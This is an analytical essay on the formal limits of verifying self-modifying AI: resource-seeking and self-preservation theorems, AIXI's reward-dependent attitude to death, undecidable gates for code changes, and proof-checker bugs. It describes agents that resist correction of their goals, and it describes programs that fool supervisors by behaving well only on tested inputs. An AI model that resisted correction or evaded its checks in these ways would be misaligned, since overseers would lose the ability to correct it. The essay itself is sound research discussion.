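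Their main theorem concerns a region whose score is the same in every state, so the agent is indifferent to it. If the agent can extract resources there without lasting loss, and those resources allow a better result elsewhere than it could achieve without them, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. This is because a plan that leaves the region alone can do no better elsewhere than the best result possible without its resources, and by assumption some other plan does better. The conclusion also holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

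In one example, every region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many ones as possible. It can burn a bit for a unit of energy and spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. If there are enough zeros elsewhere, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to. The paperclip maker would treat farmland near the factory much the same way if its utility function didn't refer to farms.

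This theorem is about taking resources and doesn't establish that agents preserve themselves. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that powerful AI systems will probably have incentives to preserve themselves too, but they acknowledge that their model handles self-preservation only crudely. The agent stands outside its universe, so nothing in any region can damage it. A special rule could represent its death by removing all its useful actions once certain regions enter certain states. Even then, the agent's utility function never changes, so the model can't show whether the agent would protect it. The agent also finds the best plan without effort, which they concede is unrealistic. A faster planner could enter the model as a resource that lets the agent act more often, but the agent would never have to check whether the planner was any good.

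### Which agents keep their goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model an agent that can rewrite itself. Each of its actions combines something it does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. The agent values a course of action by adding up the utility it expects at each future step, multiplying by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so that later steps count for less. How the agent uses its ability to rewrite itself depends on how it calculates this sum.

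A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. If someone offers it a utility function that always returns the maximum score, no other choice scores higher than accepting. After that, the number of paperclips no longer affects its score.

An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts events as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions whatever it installs. It therefore rates the faster planner, a broken planner and no change as equally good, and may wreck itself by accident.

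A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that the policy it installs will make the later choices. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise, though it may install one that would act badly in situations it never reaches. Bill Hibbard had already shown, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent which judges changes by its present utility function won't rewrite that function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain, a condition that Everitt and colleagues drop.

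Omohundro's conclusion therefore depends on how an agent evaluates the future, and high intelligence doesn't guarantee the realistic kind of evaluation. A hedonistic agent might be an excellent planner and use that skill to gain access to its own settings.

Even a realistic agent may not protect its standards of reasoning. Everitt and colleagues point out that exploration usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so a realistic agent may turn itself into one that doesn't explore. For example, it might turn itself into a planner that never tries new steel suppliers. If its designers meant it to learn its goal gradually by updating its utility function, it may modify itself to stop learning. It will also resist designers who want to correct a goal they specified badly.

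The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and always picks the best option, so it has nothing left to check. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes these assumptions and finds that imperfect choice is much more dangerous than imperfect knowledge. Suppose an agent's choices can fall short of the best option by up to ε in expected value, and its discount factor is γ. After *t* steps of possible self-modification, its loss can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ), the most utility it could ever obtain.

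The loss can grow because of discounting. If a change will lose the agent 100 units far in the future, that loss may count as only 0.01 today, and a slightly careless agent can overlook it. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the formula reaches its ceiling of 100 after a little over 900 steps. But an agent that chooses perfectly and has slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discounting does not get worse with time, and its worst case is the same as that of a similar agent that can't modify itself. Tětek and colleagues stress that these results are worst cases and assume nobody corrects the agent. Still, every real agent chooses imperfectly, so even one that evaluates the future realistically can't rely on Everitt and colleagues' theorem to keep its goal safe.

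### When an agent prefers to stop

Whether an agent values continued operation can depend on the arbitrary zero point of its reward scale. The evidence comes from work on AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every program that might describe its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Some of the programs stop making predictions partway through, and because of the halting problem no algorithm can identify and exclude them all in advance. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1.

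*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it never observes or does anything again. The paper proves that a reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with zero reward at every step. Nobody has to program that zero, because it follows from how the agent adds up its rewards.

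*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which the effect is easy to calculate. At each step, the agent can take a safe action for a reward of 1 or a risky action for a reward of 2, but the risky action has a one-half chance of killing it before it collects the reward. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent should play safe. If the agent couldn't die, subtracting 3 from both rewards would lower the value of every plan by the same amount, and its choice wouldn't change. But a dead agent still gets zero, so after the subtraction playing safe is worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −1/3, and the agent should take the risk.

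Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about actions that bring certain, immediate death. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids such actions as long as an alternative has some value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Both theorems concern AIμ, which knows its true environment from the start, whereas AIXI has to learn about its environment. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers might use the effect of negative rewards to make an agent destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. They add that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

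Each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk. If it goes on surviving, its estimate of the chance of death on its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. Only its own death could correct this belief, and it can't learn from that. An agent that had installed twenty new planners without a crash would therefore need other evidence about the next one, such as what had happened to similar machines.

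The shortfall need not be interpreted as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying, and they think it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. That weakens the claim that AIXI in particular estimates its chance of dying. The arithmetic still applies to any agent that scores shutdown as zero and everything else below zero.

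The phrase "capable agent seeking to preserve itself" therefore covers fewer agents than one might expect. The agent needs a goal that its own later actions, or those of a successor, would advance. It must foresee what its modifications will do and judge the results by its present goal. To value its own continued operation as well, it must expect to achieve more by running than by stopping. Capability helps with foresight but doesn't ensure that the agent meets the other conditions. For an agent that meets them all, losing its goal is almost always harmful, whereas shutdown and a change in its standards of reasoning are harmful only if they interfere with the goal. The parity argument and Omohundro's worries are both about such agents.

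### Undecidable survival

Suppose the paperclip maker rejects the new planner and never changes its own code again. Whether it can keep running may still be an undecidable kind of question, because the world can be as hard to predict as a program.

The factory's power supply could contain a computer that runs a Turing machine T, one step a day, and cuts the power if T halts. Whatever the AI does, it can stay on forever only if T runs forever. An algorithm that could determine from a description of any world whether an agent can survive in it indefinitely would therefore solve the halting problem. No procedure can even confirm every case in which survival is possible, since it would then confirm every case in which a program never halts. Success is easier to confirm for a task that the agent can finish. If some plan is guaranteed to produce a thousand paperclips, a search through all plans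 will eventually find one.

This example needs a world with unlimited memory. If the agent only has to last for a fixed number of steps, the question becomes decidable, although it can still be intractable. A fast method exists if the world has a fixed, finite set of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. The agent first crosses out every state in which the machine is off. It then crosses out any state in which every available action might lead to a crossed-out state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The agent can guarantee its survival if and only if its present state has not been crossed out.

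Planning can be undecidable even in a world with finitely many states if the agent can't see which state it is in. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every planning problem of this kind, whether some plan has more than a given chance of success. The result depends on the agent having only probabilistic information about the state of the world and no fixed limit on how long it may act. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) also notes that nobody can set a bound in advance on the length of a successful plan. As the agent keeps acting, the probabilities it assigns to the states can take infinitely many values, so there is no finite list of cases to check.

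The proof uses machines that read a string of symbols and move at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on each symbol. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether some string gives it more than an even chance of ending in an "accepting" state. To turn this into a question about survival, suppose the paperclip maker gets no feedback and has one button to feed the machine each symbol, plus a "finish" button. Pressing "finish" makes the AI safe forever if the machine is in an accepting state, and otherwise shuts it down for good. So that the AI gains nothing by waiting, each press of a symbol button also has a one-half chance of immediately triggering a fair coin toss between these two outcomes. If the AI never presses "finish", it has exactly an even chance of surviving. It can do better if and only if there is a string that the machine accepts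 with more than an even chance.

Several restrictions make such questions answerable again. If the agent can see the state, it can find a good policy in polynomial time by linear programming, as *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* explains, provided that the description of the world lists every state. If the agent asks for certain survival instead of a good chance of it, it can ignore the exact probabilities and consider only which states are possible. There are finitely many sets of possible states to check.

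For an agent that can't observe the state of its world and wants a high average reward over the long run, even approximating the optimal value is undecidable in general. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem becomes decidable under a less obvious restriction, that the world is ergodic. Roughly, this means that the effects of the starting state fade with time. This won't help much with survival. If shutdown is permanent but avoidable, whether the machine starts on or off can matter forever, so the world isn't ergodic.

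Discounting helps more. Madani and colleagues' result covers exact questions about discounted reward, but an agent can always approximate the answer by looking far enough ahead. With a γ of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, everything after the first thousand steps is worth less than 0.005, out of a maximum total of 100. But when an imperfect agent can also modify itself, heavier discounting makes its performance deteriorate faster in Tětek and colleagues' worst case, because the agent has more reason to ignore the later harm from a bad modification.

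None of this prevents a particular machine from surviving, or from knowing that it probably will. As with programs, the undecidable problem is judging every possible case, and the paperclip maker only has to deal with the one world it is in. If it has some control over its surroundings, it can also make them easier to predict, for example by adding sensors to see what state the factory is in, or by installing a generator so that it no longer depends on a power supply it can't inspect.

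## Limits on checking a program's changes to itself

If the paperclip maker keeps accepting new planners, both it and the factory's owners need a way to tell good ones from bad. Moser and colleagues study gates, which are verifiers for this job. A gate takes the current program *p* and a candidate *q*, and either accepts *q* as the replacement or rejects it. Test suites, reward models and automated code reviewers are all gates in this sense.

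A very simple score for programs helps show how good a gate can be. A program's score J is 1 if, when run on the input 0, it eventually halts and outputs 1. The score is 0 if it outputs anything else or never halts. Replacing *p* with *q* is an improvement if J(*q*) > J(*p*), which means that *p* scores 0 and *q* scores 1. A sound gate accepts only improvements, and a complete gate accepts all of them.

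### A candidate that is good only if rejected

Moser and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that no gate is both sound and complete. Let V be any gate, and let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so that any program scoring 1 would improve on it. Let *q* be a candidate that runs V on the pair (*p*, *q*). If V accepts, *q* outputs 0, so V has accepted a program that doesn't improve on *p*. If V rejects, *q* outputs 1, so V has rejected an improvement.

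If V accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0, so V has approved a change that is not an improvement. If V rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement.

The only delicate step is having *q* pass its own code to V, which Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees is always possible. The proof also requires V to halt, because if V ran forever on this pair, *q* would run forever too and score 0, and V would have been right not to accept it.

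Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect gate for a fixed *p*. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* pairs that limit with a theorem that self-modification can reach any source code. A program could therefore turn into any other program, but it has no general way to predict whether the result would be better. Moser and colleagues' proof adds a procedure that takes the code of any gate and produces a candidate that the gate misclassifies.

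Adding *q* to a list of exceptions doesn't fix the gate, because the patched gate is a new program and the recipe produces a new candidate that defeats it. No finite list is long enough, because if V misjudged only finitely many candidates for this *p*, a table of corrections would make it perfect, and Theorem 1 rules that out. So every gate misjudges infinitely many candidates, although many may be trivial variants of one another.

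The simple score is only for convenience, and J can be any behavioural property with two comparable values that programs can achieve, such as a success rate on a benchmark, the expected reward over a fixed number of steps in a random environment, or a safety score that is 1 if the program never orders steel from a banned supplier. The candidate *q* then imitates a known bad program if V accepts it and a known good one if V rejects it. The same argument covers a team of programs in which the gate checks a replacement for one member, as long as some replacements make the team succeed and others make it fail. It doesn't automatically cover a score that depends on speed, because *q* spends time running V before it does anything else.

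Rejecting *q* does little harm, because a rejected *q* behaves exactly like the known good program. The engineers can install that program instead, and it should be much easier to approve. Accepting *q* is the dangerous mistake, and a gate can avoid it by rejecting any change it can't verify. Theorem 1 is therefore a much bigger problem for someone who wants to automate the whole process and never reject a good change than for someone who mainly wants to keep bad changes out.

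### Searching for one good change

Requiring a gate to judge every candidate may be too strict. A company that wants a better planner needs to find only one and can skip any candidate that looks strange. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a search procedure S, which receives the current program and the code of a generator that proposes candidates one after another. S must always halt. If it returns a candidate, that candidate must come from the generator and be an improvement. If the generator offers at least one improvement, S must return a candidate. It doesn't have to find the best candidate or classify the others.

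By Theorem 2, no such procedure exists. The proof uses a generator that always proposes the same program, *q*. When run, *q* applies S to the current program, which again scores 0, and to the generator's code. If S returns nothing, *q* outputs 1, so *q* was an improvement that S missed. If S returns a candidate, it must be *q*, since the generator proposes nothing else. But in that case *q* outputs 0, so S has returned a program that is not an improvement.

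With this score, the search would be easy if the generator were guaranteed to offer at least one improvement, because S could run all the proposals in parallel and return the first that outputs 1. Without that guarantee, it is hard to determine when S should stop searching.

Proposition 1 shows that adding randomness to the gate doesn't help, even though *q* can't do the opposite of a verdict it can't predict. Suppose a gate flips coins and, for every pair of programs, reaches the right verdict with a probability of at least two thirds. An ordinary program can run the gate on every possible sequence of coin flips, work out how likely it is to accept, and adopt the more likely verdict. If the gate halts however the coins fall, it can use only finitely many flips on a given pair, so this calculation ends. The program is then right about every pair without using randomness, which contradicts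 Theorem 1. The conclusion still holds if the gate merely halts with probability one, by a theorem that Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro published in 1956.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for anyone to write *q* on purpose, but *q* still exists. A system that sees enough of the gate's verdicts may also learn to predict them. Giving the gate a memory doesn't help either, because in each memory state it amounts to an ordinary gate with its own bad candidate.

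Moser and colleagues don't count a gate that consults a person as a computable procedure, so the theorems don't constrain it. For this reason, they suggest relying on human judgment from outside the loop. But this is no evidence that people would do better, and a person reading a million lines of new code will make many mistakes.

### Time limits

In practice, each test is limited to some number of steps, T. The bounded score J_T is 1 if the program outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Moser and colleagues also limit the number of proposals and the time the generator may spend on each.

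Theorem 3 states that under these limits a search procedure can provide both guarantees. The procedure runs the current program for up to T steps, generates and runs the proposals one at a time, and returns the first with a higher bounded score. If every proposal is generated within its step limit and at least one has a higher bounded score, the search finds one. If each run and the generation of each proposal are limited to a million steps, a search through a hundred proposals simulates at most 201 million steps.

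The program that defeated S can't defeat this search. To act against the search's result, *q* would first have to run the entire search, which includes simulating *q* for up to T steps. If *q* finished within T steps, its run would contain a complete simulation of itself plus some extra steps, which is impossible. So *q* runs out of time and scores 0, and the search correctly doesn't select it.

Fixing the limits in advance restores the guarantee. The limits can be arbitrarily large and can differ from case to case, provided that the search procedure can compute them before it starts.

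The same method works for a planner that interacts with a simulated factory, though it needs more assumptions. There must be finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, and a cap on computation per decision, with a default action if the planner exceeds the cap. The gate can then list every possible history and calculate the expected reward. This may be impractical even though it is decidable, because ten possible observations over twenty rounds can produce 10²⁰ histories. Rewards and probabilities must also be computable fractions. If they can be arbitrary computable real numbers, no algorithm can always tell whether two scores are equal, so a cautious gate should accept only gains larger than a known margin.

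### A rising score and a worse program

Theorem 3 guarantees improvement only in the bounded score. Proposition 2 shows that the true score, which has no time limit, can fall at every step while the bounded score rises.

Suppose there are ten tasks, numbered 0 to 9, and a program's true score is the number it eventually gets right. Its measured score counts only those it gets right within T steps. The original program solves all ten, but it idles for T + 1 steps before each answer, so its measured score is 0. The first update answers task 0 immediately, gives a wrong answer to task 9, and is still slow but correct on the other eight. Each later update makes the same change to another pair of tasks.

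| Updates accepted | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all five updates, and the program then solves half as many tasks as it did at the start. Each update replaces two slow successes with one fast one, and the gate stops measuring before the slow ones would occur. No update refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it.

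Whether this counts as damage depends on what the tasks are for. If the factory needs each answer within a second, an answer that arrives in an hour is useless, so the updates are improvements. But they do serious harm if the factory needs a correct design for a new machine and can wait a week for it.

In this example, the true score can't be lower than the measured score, because a program that is right within T steps is also right without a time limit. This guarantee fails if a program can pass a test without doing the job, for instance by recognising the test. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss in the table. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system proposing updates adapted to the schedule of these longer checks.

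### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is about predicting the effect of a change from the program as it stands. As before, the computable function Φ turns the current program into its successor. "Safe" stands for any non-trivial behavioural property. The theorem has three conditions:

- If two programs compute the same function, their successors also compute the same function.
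- A program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and so is its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe. Preserving this status is a behavioural property by the first condition. It is also non-trivial, because the program that never outputs anything has the property and the safe program with an unsafe successor lacks it. The property is therefore undecidable by Rice's theorem.

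The proof is correct, but the first condition is restrictive, since a system that edits its own source text may well treat two programs differently even if they compute the same function. Moser and colleagues' Theorem 1 has no such condition because it applies regardless of how the candidate was written.

Gumbau Mezquita then draws a much stronger corollary. He claims that even if we know the current program is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be, and that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. He therefore holds that only narrow AI can ever be permanently certified.

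The corollary doesn't follow, and his own illustration of the theorem contradicts the corollary's first part. In the illustration, a program is safe if it halts on every input. The change produces a successor that gives the same answer as the original program on input 0 and runs forever on every other input. All three conditions hold. But the successor of a safe program is never safe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is right about the successor of every program we know to be safe.

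A different example refutes the claim about systems that keep changing. Let a program be safe if it halts on every input and outputs only even numbers. If the current program computes a function *g*, its successor, given input *y*, first computes *g*(0), then outputs *g*(*y*) + 1 if *g*(0) is 0 and *g*(*y*) + 2 otherwise.

The theorem's conditions all hold. The successor's behaviour depends only on the function *g*. A program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and so is its successor, which gets stuck computing *g*(0) and never outputs anything either. The program that always outputs 0 is safe, but its successor always outputs 1, which is unsafe. Therefore, no algorithm can determine for every program whether this change preserves its status.

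If the system starts with the program that always outputs 2, the next version always outputs 4, the one after that always outputs 6, and so on. The system never computes the same function twice, so it never stops changing in Gumbau Mezquita's sense. A short proof shows that it is also safe forever. The first version outputs a positive even number on every input. If any version *g* does that, then *g*(0) isn't 0, so the next version adds 2 to every output, and its outputs are also positive and even.

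We can also check whether any other safe starting program will have only safe successors by running it once on the input 0. If the answer is 0, the next version will output odd numbers. If the answer is a positive even number, it can only grow, and every later version will be safe.

This is compatible with the theorem because the hard cases are programs whose safety is still unknown. One such program runs a Turing machine T and outputs 0 if T halts. If T halts, the program is safe and the change makes it unsafe. If T never halts, the program is unsafe both before and after the change, which counts as preserving its status. An algorithm would have to determine whether T halts to tell these cases apart. But anyone who had already certified the program as safe would know that T halts, so they would not face this difficulty.

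Some changes make the successor's safety undecidable even when the original programs are plainly safe. Suppose that safety is defined as before, that the Turing machines are numbered, and that the successor computes *g*(0) and halves it (rounding down) to get the number of a machine. On input *y*, the successor runs that machine for *y* steps, then outputs 1 if the machine has halted and *g*(*y*) if not. The program that always outputs 2*m* is obviously safe, but its successor is safe if and only if machine *m* never halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every *m*. So the first part of the corollary holds for only some ways of changing a program, and developers who can choose how their system changes should choose a way that they can reason about.

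A program that outputs ever larger even numbers is hardly a general intelligence, but the theorem's conditions don't include generality. If Gumbau Mezquita objected on that ground, he would need a further argument that general systems can't change in a provably safe way. A more flexible example combines the step limit and the output filter that Melo and colleagues proposed. A fixed shell runs an arbitrary program for at most a million steps on each input, passes on the output if it is an even number, and outputs 0 otherwise. The whole system halts on every input and outputs only even numbers whatever the inner program does, so the inner program can rewrite itself without limit as long as it can't change the shell.

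He discusses arrangements of this kind, which engineers call shielding, and objects that they reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement. He is right, because the shell in the example cuts off any calculation that needs more than a million steps. Shielding also works only when a program can recognise an unsafe output. But a shielded system can still change, even though it gives up some possible improvements.

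Gumbau Mezquita also argues that nobody can renew a certificate before a change takes place, so the new version always acts for a while without one. But Φ is computable, so anyone can work out the successor's code and examine it before running it, keeping the old version in charge until the check is finished. The check may fail to reach an answer. He acknowledges this option and says its drawback is lost availability. A factory that changes its planner once a month could probably wait, but an agent that rewrites itself every second might not be able to.

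### Who checks the checker?

Several lines of safety research rely on some version of the idea that AI can check a powerful AI when people can't, for example by having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this idea leads to an endless regress. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, so it will miss some bad changes. A supervisor strong enough to represent everything the system might do must itself be a general, self-modifying AI. Somebody then has to check whether it will remain a good supervisor, and adding another supervisor to do that raises the same question.

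The claim about weak supervisors holds for supervisors that only watch a system's outputs. For any fixed schedule of tests, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of programs that behave well on every input tested and badly on all the others. But a supervisor can also read code and proofs. The argument about the shell covers infinitely many inputs in a few lines, and a simple program can check it without running the inner program.

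His other assumption, that an adequate supervisor must be able to modify itself, is unnecessary. A proof checker can stay unchanged while the system it supervises changes. By his own account, an unchanging system can hold a permanent certificate, so the tower of supervisors can end with a fixed checker.

Such a checker can be far less capable than the system that finds the proofs. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another verifies it, and give the design goal as "a small trusted checker facing potentially untrusted search". In Lean, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, the trusted part is a program called the kernel, which checks that each step follows from the axioms, the rules of inference and earlier results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that if a language model writes the proof, people have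 to trust the checker but not the model's reasoning.

The most striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge produced the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code. It had no human-readable version, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. No person had to understand the argument first, and none of the checkers could have discovered it.

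Gumbau Mezquita lists this approach as a containment method called proof-carrying code. The AI has to supply a proof of safety before it acts, and a fast verifier checks the proof. He objects that the AI will be unable to take some safe actions because their proofs are too complex, and that the check has no general guarantee of correctness. The first objection is right because the checker is sound but not complete (a later section discusses the improvements it misses). The second objection is right only if the checker itself might be faulty.

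A proof checker might itself have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that allowed a malicious program running alongside the kernel to make it accept a proof of any statement, including a false one (Lean, 2026). Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, the developers fixed another, which could be exploited even when people used the tool recommended for checking possibly dishonest proofs (Lean, 2026). An independent checker called nanoda didn't share that bug, but it had a different one, and Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

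*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) reports that Lean had certified invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It warns that a small defect in the kernel can spread from one faulty result to every later result that relies on it, and it concludes from such failures that the regress remains unbroken. This is a serious worry for AI safety, where the system writing the proof may be much better than people at finding bugs and may have a reason to use them.

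But people can repair a fixed checker and verify it in a way that they can't yet verify a large neural network. Carneiro (2026) proved parts of Lean's kernel correct in *Lean4Lean* and found a soundness bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with several independent checkers, written in different programming languages. They ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof so that no hidden program could interfere. Two of the checkers had a formal proof that they could never accept a false theorem.

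That last guarantee assumes working hardware and the axioms of set theory, which can't prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent. If Gumbau Mezquita means that every certificate rests on assumptions, he is right, but so does every theorem in mathematics. The regress he describes would be much worse than relying on a proof checker, because each new supervisor would be as hard to understand as the system below it. A proof checker leaves few assumptions, and they stay the same as the supervised system becomes more capable, although that system may get better at finding bugs.

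Deciding what the checker should prove is a harder problem. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how, over fifty years, the main worry about machine-checked proofs shifted from whether the computation could be trusted to whether the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2026 audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of formal problems, including statements that were true only because their conditions could never be met. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because experts had already agreed on a formal statement that fits on a page. Nobody has written a comparable statement of what it would mean for the paperclip maker's next planner to do no harm.

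## Whether the AI faces the same difficulty as its makers

The factory's owners want to know whether the new planner will do any harm, and the paperclip-making AI wants to know whether the planner will still pursue paperclips. According to the parity argument, if the theorems keep the owners from answering their question, they also keep the AI from answering its own.

The two questions came up together in an early forum discussion, *Is it possible for an intelligence to simulate itself?* One participant wondered whether something like the halting problem might limit proofs of "goal-stability and general friendliness". Another replied that the halting theorem shows only that some badly written programs can't be analyzed, and that it doesn't seriously limit proofs that programs are correct. The reply is nearly right, but the program Z, which searches for a contradiction in ZFC, is short and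 well written, and ZFC can't prove that it runs forever if ZFC is consistent.

### The argument and its premises

The parity argument has three premises:

1. The theorems apply to every computable verifier, whoever runs it.
2. "My successor keeps my goals" is a behavioural property, just as "this AI is safe for people" is.
3. An agent that tries to preserve its goals needs to know whether a successor has that property.

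If all three are true, anyone who thinks the theorems rule out safe AI faces a dilemma. If the theorems prevent any agent from verifying that its goals will survive self-modification, then a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips is no better able to keep that goal than one that people built to be safe. If such a superintelligence can verify its successors, then the theorems don't forbid verified goals, including goals that people choose.

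*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) in effect takes the second option by advising developers to build models with guarantees from the ground up. An AI that designs its own successor could follow the same advice.

Premise 1 is true, and it limits the agent just as it limits its makers. Rice's theorem applies to any program, regardless of who wrote it, how fast it runs or how clever it is, and a superintelligence's verifier is still a program. But neither the makers nor the agent need a verifier that is right about every program. The agent can choose a successor that it knows how to check, just as engineers can.

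Proofs are a partial exception, because the agent may be worse off than its makers. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent about to rewrite its code would want to be sure that every theorem its later self proves is true. It can't prove this even about its present reasoning. Makers who reason in a stronger formal system than the agent's don't have that particular problem.

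Premise 2 holds under the critics' own definitions. Gumbau Mezquita defines an alignment property without mentioning people or their welfare, so his theorems also cover the paperclip maker's requirement.

Even so, the agent's question and its makers' may not be equally hard, because some undecidable problems are harder than others. A device that always answered halting questions correctly could determine whether any given program ever breaks a prohibition, such as a ban on ordering from one supplier. We would ask it whether a search for a violation ever halts. But the device couldn't determine, for every program, whether the program will make paperclips forever. To confirm that, we would have to know that another paperclip always follows, however many the program has already made, which amounts to infinitely many halting questions. An open-ended goal can therefore be strictly harder to verify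 than a rule that protects people.

Premise 2 is false if "keeps my goals" refers only to code. If the paperclip maker stores its utility function in a file, anyone can check that the successor has an identical file. But the successor might never use that file. The agent needs a successor that acts on the function, so "keeps my goals" has to refer to behaviour.

The agent also cannot avoid the difficulty by letting the standard change along with the program. Gumbau Mezquita considers this idea for safety but objects that a criterion that adapted to whatever the system did would approve everything. Similarly, if the paperclip maker judged each successor by the successor's own goals, it would approve a successor that wanted only to make staples.

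Premise 3 is the weakest. Some agents don't care what their successors pursue. An agent that does care needs an answer only about the successor it is considering, not about all programs, and it may act without being certain. So even if no agent could get a certificate, some agents would keep improving themselves.

This also makes the first half of the dilemma less comforting than it sounds. A successor can keep a goal even if nobody has proved that it will, and if the goal drifts, the result may be just as dangerous to people as the goal of making paperclips. The other half only removes an objection, since knowing that no theorem forbids a verified goal doesn't help anyone write one. The parity argument is a good reply to the claim that undecidability is an obstacle only to safe AI. But it doesn't show that keeping an AI safe is as easy as keeping it devoted to paperclips, because the theorems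 don't account for several practical differences between the AI and its makers.

### Copying a goal

People find it very hard to say exactly what they want an AI to value. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* separates this problem, outer alignment, from inner alignment, which is whether the model pursues the goal it was given. The theorems concern inner alignment. An AI that wants to pass on exactly the goal already in its code could skip outer alignment. Its task would be even easier if that goal were as simple as counting paperclips.

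Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this advantage mostly disappears for trained AI systems. Training rewards a system according to an objective function, but the system may learn to pursue something that merely correlated with reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI used keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening them. Training always provided more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped the AI earn more rewards. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest.

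The same thing could happen to the paperclip maker. Suppose its training rewarded it for making paperclips, but it learned to value bending metal. If it trains a successor with the same objective function, the successor may discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value casting. The factory would make more paperclips, but the original machine would regard the change as a disaster. To pass on its actual goal, the machine would have to find it among billions of parameters, which its makers can't yet do either.

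An exact copy has the same parameters, so it avoids this problem, but it may still be a rival. If the machine values only the paperclips it makes itself, its copy will value only the paperclips the copy makes, and the two will compete for steel. Salib expects such goals to be common because developers reward a system only for what it does itself.

Salib shows that copying an objective function isn't enough, but he doesn't show that an AI has to locate its goal to preserve it. A commenter on the 2023 forum post *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement* argued that an AI already has its values in place and can improve the parts that don't affect them. Another commenter asked how the AI could avoid changing those values without knowing where they were. That is a good question about retraining or editing the parameters, but it has much less force if the AI adds memory or buys a faster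 chip and leaves the parameters alone.

### Self-knowledge, small steps and risk

An AI might also understand itself better than its makers do. One reply in *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine foom* ("foom" means very rapid self-improvement) suggests that a slightly superhuman AI could inspect itself deeply and experiment on copies of itself. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* adds that it could run and modify the training process that created it. That process has already produced the AI's own goals once, whereas its makers had to find a method that would produce the goals they wanted.

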